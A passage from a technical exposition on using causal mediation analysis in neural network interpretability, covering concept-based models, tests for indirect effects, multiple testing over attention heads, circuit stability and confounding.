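Rountree and colleagues ran the test on real inputs and used none of the training losses. One task was to fly an aircraft behind another. The four concepts formed two pairs, lead and lag pursuit and climb and dive, and exactly one concept from each pair was present at any time.

To compare "lead and climb" with "lag and climb", the researchers took a test input and drew similar real inputs from each group. They started with concept vectors from the first group and replaced them with vectors from the second, one concept at a time, except for the lead and lag vectors, which they replaced together. They averaged the change in output from each swap over all possible orders, which gives a Shapley value. They then divided the size of each concept's effect by the sum of the sizes. Unlike the proportion mediated, these shares always lie between 0 and 100 percent,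 but they don't show whether two effects cancel.

| Task | Model | Share through present concepts | Share if all concepts counted equally | Accuracy of concept predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 94.5% | 50% | 95.7% and 99.3% |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net without alignment losses | 88.1% | 50% | Similar |
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 50.0% | 50% | 91.2% and 98.2% |
| Driving | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 33% | 92.6% |
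| Driving | CCW-Net without alignment losses | 87.5% | 33% | 92.4% |
| Driving | CW-Net | 33.1% | 33% | 90.0% |
| Birds | CCW-Net without alignment losses | 91.3% | About 6% | 99.6% |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck model | 41.6% | About 6% | 97.7% |

(The two accuracies for the aircraft are for the pursuit pair and the climb–dive pair. The 6 percent for birds follows from an average of about seven present attributes out of 112.)

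CW-Net is an earlier design that represents each concept as a single number. It predicted the concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net, but its output depended on absent concepts as much as on present ones, so accurate concept predictions don't show that a model uses the concepts. A high score on a standard measure of how cleanly a model separates its concepts doesn't show this either, since CW-Net scored 0.998 out of 1 in the aircraft task.

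Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. In CCW-Net, a concept with a zero vector adds nothing to the output. The alignment losses added 6.4 points for aircraft and 2.3 for driving, but the driving gain is well within the variation between training runs. No bird model used the losses.

The shares also measure something narrower than they appear to in the table, because each aircraft concept's score comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same. The score for "climb", for example, includes how much the climb vector moves the output when the aircraft switches from lead to lag pursuit, but not when it switches from climb to dive. A high total for present concepts means that little of the effect passes through absent ones, but it doesn't measure how strongly climbing itself affects the controls.

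The bird attributes have no natural opposites to swap, so the researchers had to use a different measure. They set each concept to absent in turn and recorded the change in the output. In CCW-Net an absent concept already has a vector close to zero, so setting it to zero can hardly change the output, and a high score is almost automatic. The original network had also seen about 80 percent of the test images during its own training. The ordinary bottleneck model's score of 41.6 percent, though much lower, is still far above the 6 percent expected if all attributes mattered equally.

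In the driving task, the version of CCW-Net in the table, which represents each concept with one number, had an average squared error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, though both drove the track successfully. A version with sixteen numbers per concept cut the error to 0.0025, but the share through present concepts fell to 75.3 percent.

The best evidence for the alignment losses comes from a placebo. Rountree and colleagues added a fifth concept to the aircraft task that should have had no bearing on it. This placebo carried 98.2 percent of the effect without the losses and still carried 28.2 percent with them. With or without the losses, the system predicted the real concepts just as accurately, and the concept layer mediated the entire effect. A layer of named concepts can therefore fully mediate an effect even when the resulting explanation is almost completely wrong.

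Errors in the labels had a similar effect. With 10 percent noise in the aircraft labels, the share through present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent in a larger version of the system, while its accuracy barely changed.

### Whether to keep the labels

Rucker and colleagues think "full" and "partial" have little value as descriptions of results, and recommend focusing on the size and significance of the indirect effect instead. The labels depend on how strong the total effect was. If its p-value goes from 0.04 to 0.06 once the analyst controls for the mediator, the mediation is "full", but if it goes from 0.001 to 0.05, the mediation may be "partial", even though the mediator has arguably explained more. "Full" also suggests that there is nothing left to find, as it would have in the persuasion experiment.

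Ledermann and colleagues agree with much of this but want to keep the distinction in theories. The theory of planned behaviour, for instance, holds that people's attitudes affect what they do only through their intentions, whereas their sense of control over the behaviour also affects it directly. This prediction would be hard to state without the distinction. The distinction also matters for interventions, because blocking a full mediator stops the whole effect, while blocking a partial one leaves some of it.

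They object to drawing the distinction from one study's results. To claim full mediation is to claim that there is no direct effect, and a study can fail to find a direct effect for many reasons. A significant direct effect is also ambiguous. It may come from an unmeasured mediator, a confounder, or a poorly measured mediator whose influence the regression attributes to the treatment. They think researchers should normally expect partial mediation, since a model with a single mediator almost certainly leaves something out.

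They recommend reporting effect sizes. For a direct effect, one option is the share of the outcome's variance that only the treatment explains, $r_{sp}^2$. Another is Cohen's $f^2$, which compares that share with the variance that the whole model leaves unexplained:

$$f^2 = \frac{r_{sp}^2}{1 - R_Y^2}$$

Here $R_Y^2$ is the share of variance that all the predictors explain together. By convention, an effect size of 0.02 is small, 0.15 medium and 0.35 large. For an indirect effect, the suggested measure is the product $ab$ in standardised units, which has no agreed benchmarks.

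Ledermann and colleagues' own example shows that effect sizes don't always settle whether mediation is full or partial. They used data on 396 American adults to ask whether self-esteem mediates the effect of emotional abuse in childhood on negative feelings later in life. Self-esteem carried 27 percent of the total effect, negative feelings at the time of the first survey carried 39 percent, and the direct effect made up the remaining 34 percent. The direct effect was not significant, and its $f^2$ of 0.006 counts as negligible, yet it was larger than the effect through self-esteem. This is possible because the total effect was itself modest. They report partial mediation by self-esteem, which seems right.

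Kenny is less critical than Rucker and colleagues and considers the labels reasonable if researchers use them carefully. With very large samples, he would rather know the proportion mediated than whether the direct effect is significant. This is good advice when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign.

In trained networks, "full mediation" accurately describes a bottleneck, because every path from input to output passes through it. It is also a useful hypothesis about a small component, because one patched run can refute it. The labels are less useful for summarizing measured effects, since almost any component that the rest of the network can bypass is a partial mediator, whether it carries 2 percent of the effect or 98 percent. Engineers who plan to remove a gender bias by editing ten attention heads need to know how much of the bias would remain, including on the prompts where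 the direct effect is largest.

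## Testing for an indirect effect

A trained network gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt with the same patch, apart from rounding error. The indirect effect on one prompt is therefore an exact number, and researchers need a statistical test only to generalise beyond that prompt. The conclusions the test can support depend on what varied in the experiment.

| What varies | How to repeat the measurement | What the conclusion is about |
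|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Run the same network on more prompts | This network, on prompts of this kind |
| Training seed | Train the network again | The architecture and training procedure |
| Sampled outputs | Generate more answers to each prompt | The network's average answer to each prompt |

Sampling adds noise only when the outcome is a written answer that the model draws at random from its probabilities. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the success rate from ten answers has a standard error of 0.16. Generating more answers reduces that noise, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts. When the outcome is a probability, there is no sampling noise because the network computes the probability directly.

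Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish conclusions about one trained network from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, each time with a different seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Running more prompts through one of these networks would not show whether the other 24 behave the same way.

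### The Sobel test

In studies of people, the indirect effect is usually the product $ab$ from the regressions in the last section, with $a$ for the path from treatment to mediator and $b$ for the path from mediator to outcome. The Sobel test divides the product by an approximate standard error. With $s_a$ and $s_b$ for the standard errors of $a$ and $b$, the formula, as given in *Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data*, is

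$$s_{ab} = \sqrt{b^2 s_a^2 + a^2 s_b^2}, \qquad z = \frac{ab}{s_{ab}}$$

Suppose $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.3$, each with a standard error of 0.1. The indirect effect is 0.12, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.01 + 0.16 \times 0.01} = 0.05$$

This gives $z = 2.4$ and a p-value of about 0.016.

That p-value comes from a normal distribution, but the product of two normally distributed estimates is not normal. If both estimates are one standard error too high, the product is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$, which is 0.08 above 0.12. If both are one standard error too low, it is $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, which is 0.06 below. The distribution therefore has a longer tail on the right. The normal approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.022 to 0.218, while the middle 95 percent of the product distribution runs from about 0.034 to 0.232. *The Distribution of the Product Explains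 Normal Theory Mediation Confidence Interval Estimation* reports simulations in which normal intervals contained the true effect less often as the skew increased.

The approximation is worst when $a$ and $b$ are both zero. The Sobel $z$ then has a standard deviation of one half instead of 1, so a test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive about once in 11,000 tries instead of once in 20. A test this conservative also misses many small real effects.

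### Joint significance and the bootstrap

The joint significance test examines $a$ and $b$ separately instead of their product, and detects an indirect effect only if both differ significantly from zero. *High-dimensional mediation analysis for continuous outcome with confounders using overlap weighting method* defines the test's p-value as the larger of the two p-values. In the example, $a$ is four standard errors from zero and $b$ is three, so the test takes the p-value of $b$, about 0.0027. This is much stronger evidence than the Sobel test's p-value of 0.016 from the same numbers.

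The joint significance test is still conservative when both paths are zero, because two independent tests at the 5 percent level are both wrong only once in 400 tries. *PhyloMed*, which describes a mediation test for gut bacteria and other microbes, explains that this happens because the indirect effect is zero if $a$, $b$, or both are zero, and neither standard test accounts for which case applies. If one path is strong and the other is zero, the false positive rate is close to the intended 5 percent.

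The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the product from the data. From a sample of 200 patients, the analyst draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, then refits the regressions and multiplies the new $a$ and $b$. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the products form a confidence interval, which can be lopsided. If the interval excludes zero, the analyst concludes that there is an indirect effect.

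*When to Use Different Inferential Methods for Power Analysis and Data Analysis* compares six methods in simulations and finds that joint significance and the ordinary bootstrap have similar power when the assumptions of linear regression hold. When those assumptions don't hold, methods that use a bootstrap can give very different results from methods that don't.

### One effect per prompt

In a network, patching measures the indirect effect on each prompt directly, as the difference $d_i$ between the outputs with and without the patch. The paired test compares the average difference over $n$ prompts with its standard error:

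$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Alternatively, the researcher can bootstrap the prompts, keeping both outputs of each prompt together. The bootstrap is safer for ratios such as the odds in the GPT-2 gender study, where a few prompts can dominate the average.

Effects vary between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of edges (connections from one component to another) in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They describe such effects as volatile, but an average over prompts can still be precise. With that much variation, the mean of ten independent prompts would be more than six standard errors from zero.

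Hardly any component has an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost every component will show a statistically significant effect, even if that effect is negligible. Effect sizes therefore matter as much here as in studies of people, and each needs a confidence interval.

### Prompts that share a template

Both the paired test and the simple bootstrap assume that the prompts are independent. In the GPT-2 gender data, each of the 17 templates has 169 prompts. Suppose the effects on two prompts with the same template have a correlation of just 0.1. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

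$$1 + (169 - 1) \times 0.1 = 17.8$$

The 2,873 prompts would carry about as much information as 161 independent ones, so the usual standard error would be about four times too small.

Resampling whole templates fixes this problem. The researcher draws 17 templates with replacement and takes every prompt from each. Because the same professions appear in every template, it is better to draw the professions separately too. Sellam and colleagues' "Multi-Bootstrap" does this with training seeds and test examples, drawing each separately and combining the two samples. With only 17 templates the interval will be rough, and writing new templates would improve it more than adding professions.

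The correlation within a template can be much higher than 0.1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) looked for the most important edges in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. The templates fell into two groups, and the sets of edges overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over all the prompts could describe a mechanism that the network doesn't use for any of them.

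### Testing 144 heads at once

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had any effect and a researcher tested each at the 5 percent level, about seven would appear significant. Testing the network's 32,491 edges under the same conditions would produce over 1,600 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent. But the worked example would not be significant at this threshold under either the Sobel test ($p = 0.016$) or the joint significance test ($p = 0.0027$). The same effect would need a little over twice as much data to reach it with the Sobel test.

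A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected heads. The usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then selects the first $k$ heads. With $q = 0.05$ and 144 heads, a p-value of 0.0027 is small enough if at least eight heads, including the one being tested, have p-values no larger than that. The Sobel p-value of 0.016 would need 47. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which a researcher can't take for granted when all the heads run on the same prompts.

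The right correction for multiple testing depends on how the results will be used. If one in twenty heads on a shortlist for further experiments is a false positive, it does little harm. An engineer who is about to delete specific heads has more reason to prefer Bonferroni.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a third method in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They showed the model 24 descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then had it supply the word for a new description. They corrupted part of the prompt, patched in one attention head at a time from the intact run, and measured the log-probability of the right word. Their main model, Llama-3.1 70B, has 5,120 heads, so uncorrected tests could produce about 256 false positives.

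To find a threshold, they multiplied the measured effects by $+1$ or $-1$ at random and recorded the largest result among the heads. They did this 5,000 times. If the heads had no real effect, positive and negative values would be equally likely, so these maxima show how large the biggest effect might be by chance. A head counted as significant if its measured effect exceeded 95 percent of the maxima.

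Like the Bonferroni correction, this method limits the chance of any false positive. It can be less strict when heads behave alike, provided that all the effects on one prompt get the same sign. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they do this. Their threshold also selects only heads that raise the probability of the right word, not those that lower it.

The significant heads were in layers 17 to 40 when the corruption affected the 24 examples, and mostly in later layers when it affected the new description. Xu and colleagues then looked at where the selected heads attended. The heads found by corrupting the examples attended mostly to the examples before about layer 38, and their attention shifted towards the new description after about layer 40. This is useful extra evidence because the selection did not use attention patterns.

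### Fresh prompts for the selected heads

Correcting the p-values does not remove the upward bias in the estimated effects of heads chosen for their high scores. Suppose all 144 heads have a true effect of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will be about 0.26 on average, but the same head's estimate on new prompts will average zero. Selection also tends to make a head with a real effect look stronger than it is.

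The simplest solution is to select heads on one part of the prompts and test them on the rest, though this leaves less data for each stage. If ten heads are selected in the first stage, the Bonferroni threshold in the second is $0.05/10 = 0.005$, and a p-value of 0.0027 would pass. The split should be by template, since otherwise the test prompts may closely resemble those used for selection. Groups of heads need this check even more than single heads, because a search can try many combinations.

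The researcher should also choose the number of prompts in advance. Lee and Emsley (2025), in *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms*, simulated clinical trials that stopped halfway if the total effect was already significant. They corrected the main test for this early look, but not the mediation tests that followed. When there was no true direct effect, the test for a direct effect gave too many false positives in 13 of 14 scenarios, at rates of up to 7.5 percent instead of 5. Adding prompts until a head's effect becomes significant would raise the false positive rate even more.

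### How stable discovered circuits are

Researchers often want to find the circuit for a task, which is the set of edges that matter for it. Patching every edge on every prompt is slow, so they usually approximate each edge's effect by multiplying the change in its activity by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to that activity. They then average these estimates over prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

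Méloux and colleagues tested whether this search finds the same circuit when the prompts are resampled. For each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts and used each sample to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means about 72 shared edges for two circuits of 100 edges each. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8, or about 89 shared edges.

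The effects can be real even if the selection of edges is unstable. An edge can have an effect clearly different from zero and still rank 95th in one sample and 105th in the next, so a cut-off at 100 includes it only once. The approximation adds to the instability. With its simplest version, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts often exceeded the mean.

Better approximations help somewhat. The method that Méloux and colleagues used in most of their tests averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, then multiplies that average by the total change in activity. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activity during that step. When the output is a sum of separate branches, this credits each branch with exactly the change it contributes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, circuits from different samples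 overlapped about as much as with the older method, and often more.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewording prompts changes the circuit found. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites Méloux and colleagues for the claim that paraphrased prompts give markedly different circuits. But in the averages Méloux and colleagues published, circuits overlapped more with paraphrases (0.799) than with bootstrap samples. The two figures are not fully comparable because the paraphrase test left out the agreement task, on which Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates with almost separate circuits.

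### Different settings, same network

The researcher's choices can matter more than the sample of prompts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for GPT-2 small's circuit on the name-completion task with 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings, all taken from published software, included the approximation, the replacement values, the measure of success and the rule for how many edges to keep. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent.

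That figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and more than a third had 5,000 or 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges cannot overlap with one of 5,000 by more than 0.2 percent, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Nearly a quarter of the pairs had sizes this far apart.

Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the main layers involved and the rough size of the circuit. The statements for two circuits differed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next, at 28 percent, placed it in the late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the disagreement to 59 percent, while using the same sample of prompts hardly changed it.

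A fairer comparison uses only circuits of the same size and ignores size in the statement. The main layers still differed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The search therefore finds real structure, but two competent analysts could easily disagree about which layers it is mainly in. This result comes from one small model and one task. Anyone reporting a circuit can run the same check by repeating the search under other reasonable settings and counting how often each edge appears.

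### Different training runs

A circuit that passed all these tests might still be specific to one trained network. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with different random seeds, using 50 seeds for most designs and five at the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one network, they found the head in the same layer of another network with the most similar attention pattern.

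In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 overstates the similarity, since it comes from the best match among eight heads. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to be more important than the stable ones in the same layer. Similarity also fell as prompts got longer.

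These results concern attention patterns, so they do not show directly whether indirect effects change between training runs. To find out, a researcher would need to repeat the patching in each network and treat both the networks and the prompts as samples. To test whether a change to training reduces a bias, Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of networks that share a seed, one trained with the change and one without, so that differences between seeds largely cancel out.

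The training method affects stability too. Bali and colleagues found that heads matched much better across seeds when training included weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

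## Confounding in mediation estimates

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around an indirect effect, but the interval can still be centred on the wrong value if an unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, as severe illness affected both aspirin use and recovery in the drug example. Randomising the drug would not have removed this bias, because the patients would still have chosen how much aspirin to take.

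### What the data must satisfy

Analysts who estimate direct and indirect effects from recorded data usually assume sequential ignorability, which has two parts. With $X$ for the treatment, $C$ for the recorded covariates and $\perp$ for "is independent of", Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, write them as

$$\begin{aligned}
\{Y_{x',m},\, M_x\} &\perp X \mid C \\
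Y_{x',m} &\perp M_x \mid X = x,\, C
\end{aligned}$$

The first line means that, among patients with the same covariates, whether a patient gets the drug is unrelated to how they would respond to it. Randomising the drug guarantees this. The second line means that, among patients with the same covariates and the same treatment, how much aspirin a patient takes is unrelated to how well they would recover at any given dose. This requires that no unmeasured variable affects both aspirin and recovery, which nobody can verify in most observational studies.

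The data must also overlap, a condition often called positivity: patients with any given covariates must have some chance of getting either treatment and, under either treatment, some chance of taking each amount of aspirin. Finally, a patient who in fact had treatment $x$ and dose $m$ must have the outcome $Y_{x,m}$. If all this holds, recorded data give the cross-world average that the natural direct effect needs:

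$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}] = \sum_{c}\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, m, c]\; P(m \mid x_0, c)\; P(c)$$

The analyst takes the average recovery of treated patients at each aspirin dose and weights each average by how common that dose is among untreated patients. If untreated patients often take a dose that treated patients never take, there are no treated patients whose recovery can be averaged at that dose.

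### A direct effect that doesn't exist

Suppose a researcher assigns the treatment $D$ at random. Let $M$ be aspirin intake, $Y$ recovery, and $U$ how carefully patients look after their health, which nobody records:

$$M = D + U, \qquad Y = M + U$$

The treatment affects recovery only through aspirin, so the direct effect is 0, and the indirect and total effects are both 1. But the first equation implies that $U = M - D$, and substituting this into the second gives

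$$Y = M + (M - D) = 2M - D$$

A regression of $Y$ on $M$ and $D$ therefore gives $D$ a coefficient of $-1$ and $M$ a coefficient of 2, so the estimated indirect effect is twice the true one. The estimated direct and indirect effects still add up to the correct total of 1, and the regression fits the data perfectly, so nothing in its output looks wrong.

The $-1$ is the difference in recovery score between a treated and an untreated patient who both take 3 units of aspirin. The treated patient's carefulness must be 2, so the score is 5. The untreated patient's carefulness must be 3, so the score is 6. Randomisation made the two groups equally careful on average, but controlling for the mediator, aspirin intake, means comparing treated patients with more careful untreated ones.

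The same mistake can hide a direct effect. If $Y = M + D + U$, the treatment has a direct effect of 1, but substituting $U = M - D$ gives $Y = 2M$. The coefficient of $D$ is zero, and an analyst following Baron and Kenny's steps would report full mediation.

Real data are noisier. Add independent noise to both equations, and let the noise terms and $U$ each have a variance of 1. Now $M - D$ is $U$ plus noise, so half of it is the best guess at $U$, and the original example gives coefficients of 1.5 for $M$ and $-0.5$ for $D$. More patients would only make the analyst surer of the $-0.5$. (Some study designs do allow a test that can expose this kind of confounding.)

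### How strong a confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to overturn an estimate. It starts from the formula for omitted variable bias, the error from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. The bias in the coefficient of $D$ is the coefficient $U$ would have in the full regression times the coefficient of $D$ in a regression of $U$ on $D$ and $M$. In the noise-free example, these are 1 and $-1$, which gives the bias of $-1$.

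Nobody knows the units of an unmeasured variable, so these coefficients are hard to judge. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, use shares of variance instead. When the treatment is random, two shares are enough. $R_M^2$ is the share of the mediator's variance that $U$ explains once the treatment is known, and $R_Y^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that $U$ explains once both treatment and mediator are known. The size of the bias in the mediator's coefficient is then

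$$\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\, R_M^2}{1 - R_M^2}} \times \frac{\text{sd}(Y \mid D, M)}{\text{sd}(M \mid D)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation that remains after the regression. In the noisy example, $R_M^2$ is 1/2, $R_Y^2$ is 1/3 and the ratio of standard deviations is about 0.87. The bias comes to 0.5, which is the gap between the estimate of 1.5 and the true coefficient of 1.

An analyst who does not know about $U$ can instead calculate how large the two shares would have to be for an effect to vanish. Zhang and Ding's robustness value is the smallest $\rho$ for which a confounder with neither share above $\rho$ could bring the estimate to zero. In the noisy example, it is about 43 percent for the direct effect and 79 percent for the indirect effect. The direct effect is entirely spurious and, as one would hope, the more fragile of the two. Even so, a value of 43 percent could easily seem reassuring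 in a published paper.

A robustness value therefore means little without a view on which confounders are plausible. Zhang and Ding suggest comparing it with the shares that measured covariates explain. If age, income and previous illness each explain 3 percent of the variation in the outcome, a hidden variable that explains 43 percent would be surprising, unless the study failed to measure the most important variable. They also warn that the robustness value can be too pessimistic when the shares differ greatly, and recommend a table of estimates for such cases. Without randomisation there is a third share, for the treatment, and a weaker confounder is enough to make a confidence interval include zero.

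Cheng and colleagues instead try to recover the hidden confounder. A shopping site cannot observe its users' preferences, for example, but it may know their job types and postcodes. The method uses a neural network to infer a hidden variable from such proxies, together with the treatment, mediator and outcome, and then adjusts for that variable. Analysts no longer have to assume that they measured every confounder, but they must assume that the proxies contain enough information to recover the unmeasured ones, which is no easier to check. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is a weak basis for conclusive causal claims.

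### The argument that networks escape

Researchers who patch activations rarely discuss any of this, and there is a decent argument for why they needn't. It has four premises:

1. The network's arithmetic is the whole causal model. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), for example, nothing inside the network is random once the input and the intervention are fixed.
2. The researcher has the input. As Vig and colleagues point out, the input is a common ancestor of every component. It does affect both mediator and output, but it is a common cause that the researcher can hold fixed.
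3. The researcher can set any component, which, as McGrath and colleagues note, removes the arrows into it.
4. The researcher can compute the cross-world term for each prompt with a patched run, instead of inferring it from other prompts.

It follows that no hidden variable can bias the measured effect of a component on a given prompt. In the earlier example, let $D$ be a change of wording, $M$ a neuron, and $U$ some other property of the prompt that affects the output both through the neuron and by other paths. The researcher runs the changed prompt with the neuron held at its original value. The rest of the prompt is the same in both runs, so $U$ is the same too, even if the researcher doesn't know it exists. The output therefore doesn't change, and the direct effect is correctly measured as zero.

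The argument is valid. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) concludes from it that researchers with complete access may still fail to find a satisfying mechanism, and that they can no longer blame uncontrolled outside factors for the gaps in their explanations.

However, the argument covers only components. When the mediator is an input feature, such as an applicant's income, Reddy and colleagues have to assume that no hidden confounder exists in the world that produced the data. The argument also does not cover variables that are missing from the training data but have already shaped the weights. Even for components, the premises do not fully justify three common practices.

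### Averages over prompts

The premises concern one prompt at a time, but researchers usually report averages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accordingly defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs. Changing the prompts may change the average effect, even if every measurement is exact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite an epidemiological study of a stomach infection in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, so the average effect depends on the ages of the people in the sample.

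Their own results for GPT-2 small's name-completion task include a similar case. One attention head in layer 5 ranks second of 144 when the comparison prompt repeats no name, but falls outside the top 26 when the comparison prompt only swaps the two names. The two rankings measure different effects, and neither is confounded. A reader told only that the head matters can't tell which effect is meant.

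Confounding in the strict sense still occurs when the two prompts differ in more than the property of interest. Suppose a researcher patches between toxic and harmless prompts, and most of the toxic ones are about politics. A component that responds only to politics could then show an indirect effect on the output, and the researcher might describe it as a source of toxicity. Being able to set every component does not prevent this mistake, because the chosen treatment often changes the topic as well as the toxicity. The remedy is to write each toxic prompt and its harmless counterpart on the same topic.

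### Components that share a cause

Every component in a transformer has neighbours that receive the same information from earlier layers. Patching one component breaks its link to those earlier layers, so shared causes can't bias the measurement of its effect. But the result applies only when the neighbours are in the states they had during the experiment.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this leaves open when a component $A$ feeds a component $B$. Take the simplest case, where $B$ copies $A$ and both are normally 0, and consider two possible mechanisms for the output:

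| Intervention | $A$ | $B$ | Output if $Y = B$ | Output if $Y = B + A(B - A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set $A$ to 1 and let $B$ respond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 1 and hold $B$ at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Set $A$ to 1 and $B$ to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Patching one component at a time can't distinguish the two mechanisms, however many values the researcher tries. The extra term is zero whenever $A$ is at its normal value or $B$ has the value $A$ would give it. Every single patch meets one of these conditions, because patching $B$ leaves $A$ at its normal value and patching $A$ lets the network compute $B$ from it. Kadu and colleagues show that when connections are linear and mechanisms are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches leave 30 percent of the dimensions of the space of possible mechanisms undetermined for two components and 71 percent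 for five.

Connections in trained networks are not exactly straight lines, so single patches carry some information about such terms, but it is weak. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction that the connection predicts was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) under joint patching as under single patches.

The direct test, on the name-completion task, was more encouraging. Kadu and colleagues changed an upstream head in GPT-2 small and measured whether this altered the effect of replacing the output of a later head that copies names. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6 percent of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They call the result exploratory, partly because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The result suggests that the upstream head mainly changes the later head's output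 and hardly affects how the rest of the network uses that output. Single patches could not have shown this, and it may not hold for other pairs of heads.

None of this is hidden confounding in the statistical sense, because the researcher could carry out the missing interventions. But there are far too many combinations to try them all.

### Recorded activity without intervention

The argument fails completely for studies that only record activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activity accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, but an earlier layer could equally well encode some other concept that drives both this layer's activity and the refusal. In the network version of the example, a regression on recordings of $D$, $M$ and $Y$ gives the same $-1$ as it does for patients. The data are observational even though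 the experimenter could have intervened, and a component left out of the analysis acts as a hidden confounder.

Recordings can mislead even when there is no mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The AI version of the experiment used activity from the language model BERT, with random weights, as it processed 300 film reviews. Several patterns of activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations. But the classifier can still succeed, because even a random network passes on information about which words are in a review, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

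Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They list three for activation patching: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Their larger audit of 30 papers adds little, since the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details and could hardly have found a section in the main text. The recommendation is still sound, because readers need to know, at a minimum, whether a study intervened on a component or only observed it.

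### Conversation topic and toxic answers

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, December 2024) treats the topic of a conversation as a confounder when looking for the source of toxic output. A search for components that are active during toxic answers may instead find components for politics, and disabling those would also damage harmless political answers.

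In their causal graph, the prompt is the treatment, a block of ordinary neurons is the mediator, and the answer's toxicity is the outcome. Topic has arrows to both the prompt and the outcome. They asked two small language models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, to complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for provoking toxic text, and had GPT-4 label the answers. Both models were trained in ways that discourage toxic language, so only 7.5 percent of Bloomz's answers and 5.2 percent of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. The language model RoBERTa turned each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into three groups that served as topics.

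The method involves no patching. It runs each prompt once, records the activity, and reweights the records so that topic and prompt are no longer related. The basic weight for a prompt $q$ with topic $x$ is

$$\frac{f(q)}{f(q \mid x)}$$

where $f$ is how common the prompt is, overall and within its topic. Suppose there are two topics of equal size, and insults make up 3 percent of the prompts about politics and 1 percent of those about sport, so 2 percent overall. Each insult about politics gets a weight of 2/3 and each insult about sport a weight of 2, after which insults are equally common in both.

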